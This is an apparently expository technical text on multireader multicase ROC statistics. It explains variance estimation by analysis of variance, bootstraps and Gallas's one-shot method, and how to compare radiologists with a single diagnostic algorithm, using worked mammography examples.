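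This evidence applies to real studies only as far as the settings resemble them, which is in some doubt. In the 12 original settings, which statisticians have used since 1997, the correlation between two readers' errors is higher by 0.05 to 0.29 when they use the same modality than when they use different ones. Hillis and Schartz cite 20 real comparisons in which that gap was between −0.02 and 0.014, although all 20 came from two original studies. In the aortic study it was 0.13. Many real pairs of modalities may therefore be closer to the identical version than to the original settings. Hillis recommends building new settings from real data sets.

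### Where the methods run into trouble

The constraint on Cov2 − Cov3 matters most when the modalities are similar. If they are identical, the true difference between the two covariances is zero, so about half of its estimates will be negative by chance. A sufficiently negative one makes the whole variance estimate negative, so there is no standard error and no test. For example, the unconstrained variance estimate is negative for data from Franken and colleagues, who had four radiologists read 100 X-rays of newborns on film and on a computer workstation. With the constraint, the difference of 0.011 has a p-value of 0.12. Gallas's method, which needs no resampling, has the same test statistic as the unconstrained version when there are two modalities, so Hillis advises against it.

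When the constraint takes effect, the analysis reduces to a paired t-test on the readers' AUCs, with J − 1 degrees of freedom. It then estimates the uncertainty entirely from the readers' differences, and three or four readers provide little data for that.

Having few readers also makes σ²_τR hard to estimate. The estimate was zero for Franken's data and for Kundel and colleagues' study, which also had four radiologists and compared chest images on film and on screen. These estimates mean only that the spread among four people was no larger than the sampling of cases could explain, not that all radiologists do equally well with a screen.

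Both methods assume that readers' true AUCs follow a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, and that the variances are the same in both modalities. Neither assumption can hold exactly when AUCs are close to 1. When Smith and Hillis analysed each kind of MRI separately, the variance among readers' AUCs and Cov2 were both about three times as large for cine as for the more accurate spin-echo. With five readers, some of that difference may be chance, but readers also have less room to differ when their average AUC is 0.95.

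Their analysis used smooth fitted curves instead of counting pairs, and one radiologist's fitted AUC for spin-echo was exactly 1 because the ratings gave no intermediate points to fit. The program's warning suggests counting pairs in this situation. With the fitted curves, the interval for the difference runs from −0.014 to 0.095 and the p-value is 0.13, compared with 0.052 from counting pairs. In this data set, the way of computing the AUC changed the p-value more than the choice between fixed and random readers did. An interval can also extend past the possible range. Spin-echo's sensitivity averaged 0.92, and Smith and Hillis's interval for it would have reached 1.007 if the software had not cut it off at 1.

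### Split-plot designs

The fully crossed design described so far, in which every reader reads every case in both modalities, is often impractical. A radiologist may have training in only one technique, or two scans may expose a patient to too much radiation. In a *split-plot design*, the study plan leaves out some combinations of reader, case and modality. With changes to the covariances, the OR method can analyse the four split-plot designs that Hillis and Schartz describe, but statisticians have worked out DBM only for the fully crossed design.

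| What differs | Reason for using it | Change to the OR model |
|---|---|---|
| Each modality has its own readers, who read the same cases | Readers know only one technique, or the comparison is between groups such as residents and specialists | There is no Cov1 |
| Each modality has its own cases, and every reader reads all of them | Patients can't safely have both tests | Cov1 and Cov3 are zero |
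| Each reader has their own cases, in both modalities | Fewer readings for each reader | Cov2 and Cov3 are zero |
| Each group of readers has its own group of cases, in both modalities | Fewer readings for each reader, without needing as many cases as separate cases for everyone | Covariances are zero between groups |

*Clinical Performance of Contrast-Enhanced Mammography Versus Breast MRI* used two study designs. Four readers interpreted both ordinary and contrast-enhanced mammograms, which allowed a fully crossed comparison of the two. Four other readers interpreted the same patients' MRI scans, so the comparison of contrast-enhanced mammography with MRI used different readers for each method.

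Using different readers for each modality requires many more readers, because differences in reader skill no longer cancel out. The reader term contains σ²_R as well as σ²_τR, and one modality can appear better simply because it had better readers. In Hillis and Schartz's calculations from the aortic data, the fully crossed study with 8 readers and 134 cases involves 2,144 readings. With separate readers, the same power would take 20 readers, ten for each modality, and 135 cases, or 2,700 readings.

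Giving each reader or group its own cases doesn't have this drawback. As in Gallas's mammography example, it takes more cases but fewer readings.

### Software

*MRMCaov*, a free package for the statistical language R, runs the OR analysis. The user supplies a table with one row per reading, listing the reader, modality, case, the case's true status and the score. The package estimates the AUCs and their covariances by the jackknife, DeLong's formula or an unbiased method. It then prints the mean squares, F, Hillis's degrees of freedom and the confidence intervals. It can also analyse sensitivity, specificity or the area under part of the ROC curve.

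*RJafroc*, an open-source R package by Chakraborty, Philips and Zhai, implements both DBM and OR. It calculates the pseudovalues and mean squares, can treat readers, cases or both as random, and includes sample-size formulas. It can also compare a group of radiologists with a single algorithm.

A study can use such a package and still publish confidence intervals that leave out the variation between readers. In *Diagnostic assessment of artificial intelligence reconstruction on accelerated prostate MRI*, eight radiologists rated scans that AI had reconstructed from less data than usual. The researchers used MRMCaov to break down the variance but calculated the confidence intervals by resampling the patients 10,000 times while keeping the same eight readers. They state that these intervals reflect only the sampling of cases.

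## Resampling readers and cases together, and estimates without resampling

The obvious fix for a case-only bootstrap like the prostate study's is to resample the readers too. Dorfman, Berbaum and Lenth published a bootstrap analysis of multireader data in 1995, and statisticians in other fields have studied the same idea for any data that form a table. In large studies, resampling both readers and cases is far better than resampling cases alone, but it is also biased, and the bias matters most when there are few readers.

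### The two-way bootstrap

Suppose J readers have all read the same N1 diseased and N0 normal cases. The steps are these:

1. Draw J readers at random, with replacement.
2. Draw N1 diseased cases with replacement and, separately, N0 normal cases.
3. Collect the scores that the drawn readers gave to the drawn cases.
4. Compute each drawn reader's AUC from these scores, and average the AUCs.
5. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the standard deviation of the averages.

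In a study of two modalities, each round uses the same readers and cases for both and records the difference between the two averages.

A reader or case drawn more than once in a round counts each time. If a reader is drawn twice and a case three times, that reader's score for that case enters the round six times. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) states this rule for people responding to test items. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, describes the procedure as redrawing a table's rows and its columns and keeping the intersections. Every value in a round is therefore one that a real reader gave to a real case, and the procedure doesn't require fitting a statistical model first.

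The invented table of two readers and six cases has 4 × 729 = 2,916 equally likely draws. The standard deviation of the readers' average over all of them is 0.184, compared with 0.171 when only the cases change.

### Where the bias comes from

The bias is easiest to see in a simple table of J readers and K cases, such as the earlier table of 1s and 0s, whose average is the readers' average sensitivity. Each entry has four parts:

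X_jk = μ + R_j + C_k + E_jk

R_j is reader j's skill, C_k is how easy case k is for everyone, and E_jk is whatever is specific to that reader and that case. The parts are uncorrelated, with variances σ²_R, σ²_C and σ²_E, so the true variance of the table's average is

σ²_R/J + σ²_C/K + σ²_E/(JK)

In a bootstrap round, reader j comes up a_j times and case k comes up b_k times. The round's average is the sum of a_j·b_k·X_jk over the whole table, divided by JK. The variance of these averages, which is the bootstrap's estimate, follows from the behaviour of the counts:

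1. Each a_j averages 1 and has a variance of 1 − 1/J, as for any count of J draws that each have a 1-in-J chance of success. Its mean square is therefore 2 − 1/J. For b_k, replace J with K.
2. The case counts always add up to K, so R_j has a total weight of a_j·K. Because the R_j are uncorrelated, the expected contribution of the readers is the true one multiplied by the variance of a_j, which gives (1 − 1/J)·σ²_R/J.
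3. By the same argument, the cases contribute (1 − 1/K)·σ²_C/K.
4. E_jk has the weight a_j·b_k. The two counts are independent, so the variance of their product is (2 − 1/J)(2 − 1/K) − 1, or 3 − 2/J − 2/K + 1/(JK). The expected contribution of the E_jk is σ²_E/(JK) multiplied by this number.

| Part of the variance | Multiplier in the two-way bootstrap | With 3 readers and many cases | With 10 readers and many cases |
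|---|---|---|---|
| Readers, σ²_R/J | 1 − 1/J | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Cases, σ²_C/K | 1 − 1/K | 1 | 1 |
| Reader-by-case, σ²_E/(JK) | 3 − 2/J − 2/K + 1/(JK) | 2.33 | 2.80 |

The reader part is too small because the bootstrap measures the readers' spread around their own average, which is always at least as close to them as the population average is. The reader-by-case part is too large because the bootstrap can count the same noise up to three times: once as noise, once as a difference between readers, and once as a difference between cases. If reader A did well on these particular cases by luck, every copy of A has the same good results, and they look like skill. If several readers misread case D3 by chance, every copy of D3 looks like a hard case.

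McCullagh's *Resampling and exchangeable arrays* (2000) gives the same multipliers for a two-way table, written as a single fraction. Owen's formula has the 3 but not the shrinkage of the reader part, because it treats 1/J as negligible. That is reasonable for Owen's example, a Netflix data set with 480,189 customers and 17,770 movies, but not for five radiologists. Owen's description of the method as "mildly conservative" therefore can't be assumed to hold for reader studies. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that the method is valid for averages and smooth functions of the data, but the proof concerns what happens as every dimension of the table grows, so it can't be assumed to cover reader studies either.

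An AUC is the average of a table with three dimensions: readers, diseased cases and normal cases. The same argument gives each of the seven variance terms its own multiplier. With many cases, the multiplier is 1 − 1/J for σ²_R, 3 − 2/J for the two terms that involve readers and one kind of case, 3 for the term that involves diseased–normal pairs, and 7 − 4/J for the term that involves all three. The last two terms have N0·N1 in the denominator, so their multipliers hardly matter outside tiny studies. Owen and Eckles (2011), in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, extend the method to any number of dimensions by giving each observation the product of separately drawn weights, and find it mildly conservative under conditions that allow very unbalanced data.

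### When the bias matters

The two errors go in opposite directions. The standard errors below are for the invented example with a reader standard deviation of 0.03, calculated without the small diseased–normal pair terms.

| Readers | Cases | True standard error | Two-way bootstrap | Case-only bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 0.0332 | 0.0356 | 0.0283 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 0.0195 | 0.0175 | 0.0089 |
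| 3 | 20,000 | 0.0175 | 0.0145 | 0.0028 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.0300 | 0.0325 | 0.0268 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.0159 | 0.0153 | 0.0085 |
| 5 | 20,000 | 0.0137 | 0.0124 | 0.0027 |

With few cases, the two-way interval is slightly too wide because the bootstrap inflates reader-by-case noise. As cases are added, that noise fades and the interval becomes too narrow, because the bootstrap also underestimates the variation between readers. The two errors cancel at about 530 cases for three readers and 1,070 for five. The two-way bootstrap is off by at most 17% in any row, while the case-only bootstrap is off by up to 84%, so a researcher choosing between them should normally use the two-way version.

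Real data can be less favourable than this example. In the aortic study, the mean squares imply these approximate standard errors for the AUC difference:

- 0.019 from redrawing only the cases
- 0.025 from redrawing readers and cases
- 0.021 from the Obuchowski-Rockette analysis

The two-way bootstrap would overstate the standard error by about a fifth, because nearly a third of the true variance is reader-by-case noise. The case-only bootstrap would understate it, but by less. The two bootstraps agree only when readers differ little and have few individual difficulties with particular cases. The same inflation helps explain why the random-reader bootstrap was too conservative in Hansson and colleagues' simulations, where there was no reader variance to shrink.

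### Three readers

With three readers, there are 27 equally likely ways to draw the panel with replacement. One consists of the worst reader three times, and another of the best reader three times. Each has a probability of 3.7%, which is more than the 2.5% that a percentile interval cuts off at each end. With very many cases, the "95%" interval therefore runs from the lowest of the three AUCs to the highest.

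This interval misses the population average whenever all three readers are on the same side of it. If a reader is equally likely to be above or below the average, that happens a quarter of the time, so coverage is 75%. More resampling rounds don't raise coverage, because they draw from the same 27 possible panels.

An interval of ±1.96 bootstrap standard errors does no better. If readers' true AUCs are normally distributed and there are so many cases that only the readers matter, its coverage is 75% for three readers, 85% for five and 90% for nine. Coverage falls short of 95% partly because the bootstrap underestimates the variance from readers, and partly because 1.96 is smaller than the t distribution's multiplier.

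Drawing J − 1 readers in each round instead of J corrects the reader part of the variance, because the average of fewer readers varies more, by exactly the amount that was missing. However, the reader-by-case multiplier then rises to about 3, so the intervals tend to be too wide.

### Why no single bootstrap is right

McCullagh proved that no resampling scheme of this kind can fix the problem completely, even for a plain average over a full table. The only unbiased estimate of the variance that treats all readers alike and all cases alike, and uses only squares and products of the data, is

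(reader mean square + case mean square − error mean square) / (JK)

This estimate can be negative because it involves a subtraction, but a bootstrap estimate can't be negative because it is the variance of a set of numbers. McCullagh shows that every consistent estimate of this type, meaning one whose relative error vanishes as the table grows, must sometimes be negative. A bootstrap whose draws don't depend on the data therefore can't be consistent. The proof doesn't cover schemes in which the data influence the draws, but McCullagh doubted that the obvious one would work.

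The theorem is only a limited obstacle in practice. McCullagh's table shows that the two-way bootstrap fails asymptotically only when differences between readers and between cases are absent or very small. In *Bootstrapping r-Fold Tensor Data*, Owen (2011) calls the two-way bootstrap's bias "not so bad". The theorem also does not rule out combining several bootstraps, since a combination can subtract one bootstrap's estimate from another's.

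### Combining several bootstraps

In the simple table, there are three natural bootstraps. Ignoring the corrections for small J and K, they estimate different mixtures of the same parts:

| What changes in each round | Reader part | Case part | Reader-by-case part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cases | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Readers and cases | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Target | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Doubling the sum of the first two variances and subtracting the third gives the target variance, which includes each part once. For the aortic study, this gives a standard error of 0.0203, close to the 0.0207 from the analysis of variance.

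But the combination leaves the reader part at (J − 1)/J of its proper size. If V_R, V_C and V_RC are the variances from redrawing readers, cases and both, the exactly unbiased version is

J/(J − 1) × V_R + K/(K − 1) × V_C − JK/[(J − 1)(K − 1)] × (V_RC − V_R − V_C)

The earlier table of three readers and four diseased cases provides a check. Over all possible draws, V_R is 0.0139, V_C is 0.0347 and V_RC is 0.0544. The simple combination gives 0.0428, while the exact version gives 0.0556, which matches the 0.056 obtained by counting pairs of readings.

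Owen mentions a different correction, subtracting twice the variance given by a naive bootstrap that redraws individual entries of the table. This suits huge, mostly empty tables like Netflix's, but in a fully crossed study with three readers it would also remove two thirds of the case part of the variance.

### Beiden, Wagner and Campbell's method

Beiden, Wagner and Campbell turned this idea into a method for reader studies in 2000. *Analysis of Competing Classifiers using Components of Variance of ROC Accuracy Measures* (Maloof, Beiden and Wagner, 2002) sets out the steps for machine-learning algorithms, with training sets in place of readers. Applied to readers, the method uses six bootstraps of one reader's AUC at a time, averaged over the available readers and modalities. The letters r, c and m stand for the variances due to readers, cases and modality, and combinations of letters stand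 for the variances due to their interactions.

| Bootstrap variance | What it measures | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | AUC of one reader in one modality, redrawing cases | c + rc + mc + mrc |
| V2 | The same, redrawing the reader too | r + c + rc + mr + mc + mrc |
| V3 | Difference between modalities, redrawing reader and cases | 2(mr + mc + mrc) |
| V4 | Difference between two readers in one modality, redrawing cases | 2(rc + mrc) |
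| V5 | Difference between modalities for one reader, redrawing cases | 2(mc + mrc) |
| V6 | Difference between two readers in different modalities, redrawing cases | 2(rc + mc + mrc) |

The six equations can be solved for the six unknowns. V6 − V4 is 2mc, V6 − V5 is 2rc, V4 + V5 − V6 is 2mrc, and V3 − V5 is 2mr. V1 − V6/2 is c, and r is V2 − V1 − mr. Dividing the parts that involve readers by J gives the variance for an average of J readers. Maloof and colleagues used 15,000 draws for each bootstrap, although the results had settled after about 1,000.

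Estimating the variance components separately is useful because different questions depend on different components. In their simulations, the test cases contributed most of the variance of a single algorithm's AUC, but the training sets contributed more when two algorithms were compared, except in some small, difficult problems. The same reversal can occur in a reader study because a case that is equally hard in both modalities adds nothing to the variance of the difference.

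However, the equations assume newly drawn readers and cases, while the bootstrap can only redraw the ones in the study. V2 − V1 is exactly the variance of the readers' observed AUCs around their average, and part of that variance is noise from the cases. V3 − V5 has the same problem, so solving the equations without correcting for this counts some of the reader-by-case noise twice. For the aortic study, this would give a standard error of about 0.023 instead of 0.021.

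*Multireader, Multicase Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis* compared five methods on three published data sets. The Beiden-Wagner-Campbell, DBM and Obuchowski-Rockette methods gave almost identical results when readers were treated as fixed. When readers were treated as random, the three methods led to roughly the same conclusions, but the Beiden-Wagner-Campbell intervals tended to be wider.

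Critics have raised other objections to the method:

- *The model adds up independent effects, but an AUC is a complicated function of the scores.* If the scores themselves are sums of independent effects, the AUCs can't be. This is true, but calculating a variance requires only uncorrelated parts, and the seven-term expansion supplies those without assuming anything about how the scores arise.
- *The model allows AUCs below 0 or above 1.* The DBM and Obuchowski-Rockette models have the same weakness.
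- *The method seems to redraw diseased and normal cases as one group.* Drawing them separately solves this.
- *Nobody has shown that a bootstrap is valid when every score shares a reader or a case with many others.* This is the most serious objection, and McCullagh's theorem supports it for any single bootstrap.

The same critics conceded that the method had seen extensive testing and use without serious problems, and did not consider their concerns fatal.

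### Gallas's one-shot estimate

The bootstrap's expected result can be calculated with algebra, so random draws aren't necessary. In 2006, Gallas published a "one-shot" estimate, so called because it calculates the variance of the AUC in one pass through the data. It extends the pair-counting calculation for sensitivity to the three dimensions of an AUC.

In the invented six-case table, two readers and nine diseased–normal pairs give 18 comparisons, each scored 1, 0.5 or 0, with an average of 0.806. Multiplying each comparison's score by every score, including its own, gives 324 products. These fall into eight groups, depending on what the two comparisons have in common.

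| What the two comparisons share | Number of products | Average product | Average number in a two-way bootstrap round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader and both cases | 18 | 0.792 | 75 |
| Reader and diseased case | 36 | 0.639 | 60 |
| Reader and normal case | 36 | 0.667 | 60 |
| Reader only | 72 | 0.611 | 48 |
| Both cases, different readers | 18 | 0.722 | 25 |
| Diseased case only | 36 | 0.639 | 20 |
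| Normal case only | 36 | 0.667 | 20 |
| Nothing | 72 | 0.625 | 16 |

The average of all 324 products is the square of the average AUC, 0.649. Its expected value is the variance plus the square of the true average AUC. Comparisons that share nothing are independent, so their average product, 0.625, is an unbiased estimate of that last square. Subtracting one from the other leaves the variance:

0.649 − 0.625 = 0.024

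The standard error, the square root of the variance estimate, is 0.155. The variance estimate is a weighted sum of the eight averages, with weights that depend only on the numbers of readers and cases. To analyse a difference between modalities, one subtracts the second modality's comparisons from the first's and repeats the calculation on the differences.

The last column gives another explanation of the bootstrap's bias. When resampling repeats readers and cases, two comparisons that should be unrelated often share a reader or a case. In an average round, only 16 of the 324 products share no reader or case, compared with 72 in the real data. The bootstrap uses the same eight averages as the one-shot estimate but gives them the wrong weights. In 2009, Gallas and colleagues described the bias of the three-way bootstrap (readers, diseased cases and normal cases) in terms of such averages,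 and used this description to connect and improve several existing methods.

The six-case table also shows that an unbiased estimate of variance can be negative. Products that share only a reader average 0.611, less than the 0.625 for products that share nothing, so the estimated reader variance is −0.014. The standard error is then 0.155 for readers in general but 0.176 for these two readers alone, even though the broader claim should not be the more certain one. Such errors average out over many studies, but that doesn't help someone with a single study and two readers. Replacing a negative reader variance with zero avoids the problem but introduces a slight upward bias.

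The variance components also predict the variance for other numbers of readers and cases. *OneShot MRMC*, a free toolbox from the University of Arizona, estimates how the variance of the AUC depends on the numbers of diseased cases, normal cases and readers. It is based on Gallas's paper and related work by Clarkson, Kupinski and Barrett, and accepts both continuous scores and categorical ratings.

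### The iMRMC software

The FDA distributes software called *iMRMC* for this kind of analysis. It is designed mainly to analyse studies that compare the AUCs of two modalities and to calculate how many readers and cases a new study needs. It runs as a stand-alone application and includes simulation tools for checking the bias and variance of the variance estimates.

There is also an R version, the package *iMRMC*, which treats readers and cases as crossed random effects and covers measures of agreement as well as ROC analysis. It can handle any study design, including studies with missing readings. Pair counting adapts easily to missing readings because it can use whichever comparisons exist, but whether a reading is missing must be unrelated to the difficulty of the case. If radiologists skipped the images they found hardest, their AUCs would be too high, and no variance estimate would reveal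 it.

MRMC tools of this kind are "routinely used" in pilot studies, pivotal trials and the FDA's premarket review, according to the American Statistical Association's *Regulatory Science Tools to Accelerate the Development and Evaluation of Medical Products* (2026). This is a conference session description, and its example is Gallas and colleagues' 2009 framework. FDA staff helped organize the session, so they were in a position to know, but they were also describing their own agency's tools. Using the software doesn't mean that regulators have approved the analysis. According to the FDA's *Regulatory Science Tools Catalog*, the agency has not formally qualified the tools listed there or evaluated whether they suit any specific context of use.

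## Comparing several readers with a single algorithm

Statisticians designed most of these methods for two modalities and one group of readers. When a study compares nine radiologists with a single algorithm working alone, only the radiologists' side has a reader variance.

For years, few researchers needed a method for comparing several readers with a single algorithm. Computer-aided detection (CAD), an older kind of software that marks suspicious areas on images, entered American mammography as a second reader. The radiologist looks first, then sees the software's marks and can revise the interpretation. Developers therefore tested radiologists with and without CAD. Chakraborty's textbook chapter *Standalone CAD* argues that this sets a low bar, because the software isn't penalized for missing a cancer that the radiologist finds. *Standalone CAD vs. Radiologists* quotes the opposite view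 from Nishikawa and Pesce, that performing well alone is neither necessary nor sufficient for a CAD system to be useful. But showing that an algorithm is as good as radiologists requires comparing the two directly.

### The algorithm's AUC is an estimate too

A finished algorithm gives almost the same scores each time it processes the same images, and the conclusion usually concerns only that algorithm, so it is a fixed reader. Its AUC still depends on which patients were in the study, just as the radiologists' AUCs do. Treating the algorithm's AUC as a known number for the radiologists to reach ignores this dependence.

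The invented six-case table shows this. In its first bootstrap round, the readers' average AUC fell from 0.806 to 0.500 and the algorithm's AUC fell from 0.889 to 0.556. The algorithm's lead changed much less, from 0.083 to 0.056. Comparing the readers' 0.500 with the algorithm's original 0.889 would have given a lead of 0.389, mostly because of which cases were drawn.

The case-sampling variance of the difference is

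(algorithm's variance) + (variance of the readers' average) − 2 × (covariance between the two)

Treating the algorithm's AUC as a constant leaves out its variance and its covariance with the readers' AUC. The standard error is then too small if the algorithm's variance is more than twice the covariance, and too large if it is less. A constant is appropriate only when the comparison value is fixed, such as a minimum AUC of 0.80 that the researchers set before the study.

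### Three analyses

Hupse and colleagues (2013) compared a CAD system with nine radiologists on 200 mammograms, 120 normal and 80 with one malignant mass. Readers rated each case from 0 to 100 and marked the most suspicious spot. The researchers measured how many cancers each reader located correctly at false-alarm rates of 5% and 20%. They used a t-test to compare the nine radiologists' results with the CAD system's single result at each rate. The difference was not significant at 5% (p = 0.17), but at 20% the CAD system was significantly worse (p ≤ 0.001).

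The t-test bases its uncertainty only on the spread among the nine radiologists, so it treats the mammograms as fixed. The study's findings suggest that the choice of cases mattered. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *CAD could work as second reader, Dutch researchers say*, the CAD system did better than the radiologists on cancers that the original screening had missed and on healthy women whom the screening had referred. Hupse and colleagues concluded that the performance gap was "very dependent on the dataset analyzed".

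*A comparison between a deep convolutional neural network and radiologists* (Kooi, Gubern-Merida and colleagues, 2016) compared a neural network with four radiologists on 398 small regions cut from mammograms. Half contained a cancer, and the other half were areas of normal mammograms that an older CAD system had flagged as suspicious. The network's AUC was 0.87 and the radiologists averaged 0.84. To account for both readers and cases, the researchers used the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz software, which is designed for studies where the same readers use two modalities. They entered the four radiologists as the first modality and four identical copies of the network's scores as the second, which gave a p-value of 0.253. Nico Karssemeijer, an author of both studies, had asked several ROC experts whether this was valid. They thought it probably was, but weren't sure.

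*Standalone CAD* proposes a third analysis, which needs no copies:

1. Subtract the algorithm's AUC from each reader's AUC on the same cases. This gives J differences.
2. Calculate MS(R), the sample variance of these differences. It equals the sample variance of the readers' AUCs, because subtracting the same number from each leaves the spread unchanged.
3. Use the jackknife on every AUC, including the algorithm's, to get Cov2, here the covariance between two readers' differences.
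4. Apply the single-modality formula, with any negative Cov2 set to zero:

SE² = MS(R)/J + Cov2

df = (J − 1) × [(MS(R) + J × Cov2) / MS(R)]²

*Obuchowski Rockette (OR) Analysis* gives these formulas for the average of one modality's readers. The first part of SE² is the squared standard error of the t-test that Hupse and colleagues used. The second part adds the case-sampling error common to all the differences, which here includes the algorithm's own sampling error. The spread between the nine radiologists does not reflect that error, but the jackknife estimate includes it because the algorithm's AUC changes each time a case is left out.

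### The mammography data

Karssemeijer supplied Chakraborty with a data set similar to the one in the 2013 study. The nine radiologists had an average AUC of 0.849 on this data set, and the CAD system had an AUC of 0.817, a difference of 0.0317. MS(R) was 0.000878 and Cov2 was 0.000924.

The t-test's standard error is √(0.000878/9) = 0.0099. Treating both readers and cases as random raises it to √(0.000878/9 + 0.000924) = 0.0320, more than three times as large. The degrees of freedom rise from 8 to about 878 (the digits match those of MS(R) by coincidence), so the multiplier for a 95% confidence interval is close to 1.96.

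| Analysis | Standard error | 95% interval for radiologists minus algorithm | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers random, cases fixed (t-test) | 0.0099 | 0.009 to 0.055 | 0.012 |
| Both random, but the algorithm's AUC a known constant | 0.021 | −0.010 to 0.073 | 0.14 |
| Readers and cases random | 0.0320 | −0.031 to 0.094 | 0.32 |
| Readers fixed, cases random | 0.0313 | −0.030 to 0.093 | 0.31 |

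The first and third rows are published results, and the other two are derived from the published intervals and variance components. The radiologists appear better in the t-test, but in the full analysis the data are compatible with an advantage for either side. Much of the difference between the two analyses comes from the algorithm's own sampling variance. Leaving it out, as in the second row, cuts the standard error by about a third.

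*Standalone CAD* also analysed how often the readers located the cancers:

| Share of cancers located | Algorithm | Radiologists' average | p-value, cases fixed | p-value, readers and cases random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 5% false alarms | 0.450 | 0.493 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| At 20% false alarms | 0.592 | 0.710 | 0.00015 | 0.042 |
| At any false-alarm rate | 0.675 | 0.783 | 0.00043 | 0.041 |

The radiologists' advantage in the last two rows survives, but only just. The t-test had made both look nearly certain.

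### Why the second and third analyses agree

Copying the algorithm's scores gives exactly the same F, degrees of freedom and p-value as subtracting its AUC. The two-modality method uses each reader's difference in AUC between modalities. When the second modality consists of copies, that difference is the reader's AUC minus the algorithm's, which the third analysis also uses. The covariances match too. For the mammography data, copying gives 2 × (Cov2 − Cov3) = 2 × (0.000724 − 0.000262) = 0.000924, which equals the Cov2 of the differences. Kooi and colleagues' p-value is therefore sound. In Chakraborty's simulations, the subtraction method also produced false positives at the expected rate.

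The copied version also reports a reader variance of zero, although the radiologists plainly differed. Chakraborty calls this an artefact and can only speculate about the cause, but the two-modality model offers an explanation. In that model, σ²_R measures the skill that a reader has in both modalities. Here each "reader" is a radiologist paired with a copy of the algorithm, and because the copies are identical, the two share nothing that sets them apart from the other pairs. All the differences between radiologists therefore go into the modality-by-reader variance, σ²_τR. The model also assumes that this variance is the same in both modalities, so it averages the radiologists' value with the copies' value of zero. Using these components to plan a new study could give the wrong number of readers or cases, and Chakraborty advises against it.

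The copied version also gives an interval for the algorithm's own AUC, from 0.752 to 0.882. This is an ordinary case-sampling interval, because the covariance between two identical copies is the variance of the algorithm's AUC. Its standard error is 0.033, close to the 0.032 that a standard approximation gives for an AUC of 0.817 with 80 diseased and 120 normal cases. *Standalone CAD* therefore seems too harsh in dismissing the interval as meaningless apart from its centre.

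### Why leaving out the readers hardly matters here

A case-only bootstrap of these data would have given nearly the right answer. The variance of a single radiologist's difference from the algorithm, Var, is 0.0014, so the case-only standard error is

√[(0.0014 + 8 × 0.000924)/9] = 0.0313

The full standard error is 0.0320, so the omission makes the interval only about 2% too short.

The reader term is relatively small mainly because the algorithm's AUC adds a large amount of case noise to the comparison. Calculated from the published intervals, the case-sampling variance is about 0.0011 for the algorithm's AUC and about 0.0004 for the radiologists' average. Averaging over nine radiologists reduces the error in their AUC, but the algorithm's AUC has no such averaging. For the radiologists' average alone, leaving out the reader term would make the interval about 5% too short.

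The algorithm's errors are also less correlated with a radiologist's (about 0.28) than two radiologists' errors are with each other (about 0.42). If the correlation between radiologist and algorithm had been higher, more of the case noise would have cancelled, and the reader term would have made up a larger share of the uncertainty.

Leaving out the variation between readers would matter more with more cases. The next table assumes that the case term is inversely proportional to the number of cases and that the estimates from the 200 mammograms are exact.

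| Cases | Case-only standard error | True standard error | Coverage of the case-only 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.0313 | 0.0320 | 94% |
| 2,000 | 0.0099 | 0.0119 | 90% |
| 20,000 | 0.0031 | 0.0074 | 59% |

The reader term would exceed the case term at about 4,400 cases. Below that number, a team that wanted more precision should add patients before adding radiologists. Even an unlimited number of radiologists would reduce the standard error only from 0.0320 to 0.0304, while doubling the number of mammograms would reduce it to 0.023.

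The 2% figure is uncertain because it comes from nine people. Allowing for chance variation in MS(R), the data are compatible with anything from no omission to one of about 15%.

Like a bootstrap, a permutation test can account for variation between cases but not between readers. *FOCUS* (2026), a study of AI for diagnosing brain and spinal tumours during surgery, used a permutation test to compare the AI with the mean of six readers. For each case, the researchers took the difference between the AI's result and the readers' mean. They then reversed the signs of these differences at random, 10,000 times, to see how large an average difference could arise by chance. Every permutation uses the same six readers, so the test supports a conclusion about those six. The p-value alone doesn't show whether the uncertainty left out is closer to 2% or 50%.

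### A misleading label

Anyone repeating these calculations should watch for a label in *Standalone CAD*. Its table of variance components lists 0.000878 under σ²_R, but that number is MS(R), the variance of the radiologists' observed AUCs. It still contains noise from how each radiologist handled these particular cases. Removing that noise gives the reader variance proper:

σ²_R = MS(R) − Var + Cov2 = 0.000878 − 0.0014 + 0.000924 = 0.0004

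The standard deviation of the radiologists' true AUCs is therefore about 0.020, not 0.030. The copied version confirms this. Its modality-by-reader variance is 0.0002, which is the average of 0.0004 for the radiologists and zero for the copies.

The published p-values and intervals are unaffected, because the formula for SE² uses MS(R). The label matters only if someone adds 0.000878/9 to the case-only variance, which counts the reader-specific noise twice and makes the omission look like 5% instead of 2%. The discrepancy is much larger for cancers located at 5% false alarms. The table lists 0.0095, which would mean a standard deviation of almost 0.10 between readers, but the corrected estimate is −0.011. A variance cannot be negative, so this estimate suggests that the nine radiologists differed no more than the sampling of cases would explain.

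### Training the algorithm again

The analysis so far includes no variance for the algorithm comparable to reader variance. This is correct if the conclusion concerns one finished product. But research papers often make a broader claim, for example that a certain kind of network, trained in a certain way, reaches the level of radiologists. If the developers trained the network again, from different random starting values or on different images, they would get another algorithm with a somewhat different true AUC. The study tests only one of the algorithms that the broader claim covers.

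*Standalone CAD* notes that a CAD system doesn't always give identical results on the same images, but varies less than a radiologist does between readings. It reasonably ignores the algorithm's inconsistency for this reason. But the comparison covers repeated runs of one finished program, so it doesn't show how much two separately trained versions would differ.

If true AUC varies across trained versions with variance σ²_A, the full σ²_A is added to SE², because the study tested only one version. Suppose, for illustration, that σ_A is 0.01. With the 200 mammograms, the standard error would rise only slightly, from 0.0320 to 0.0335. With 20,000, it would rise from 0.0074 to 0.0124, and training would contribute more to the variance than readers and cases together.

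A study with one version of the algorithm can't estimate σ²_A, however many readers and cases it has. The developers would have to train several versions and have each one score the same cases. The study would then have two groups of "readers" of unequal size, perhaps nine radiologists and five versions of the algorithm. In a conference talk, Hillis extends the Obuchowski-Rockette method to groups of unequal size. The talk's example compares 53 Australian breast radiologists with 15 from Singapore, but the design is much the same. The analysis would need to allow a different variance in each group, since there is no reason to expect trained versions to differ as much as radiologists do.

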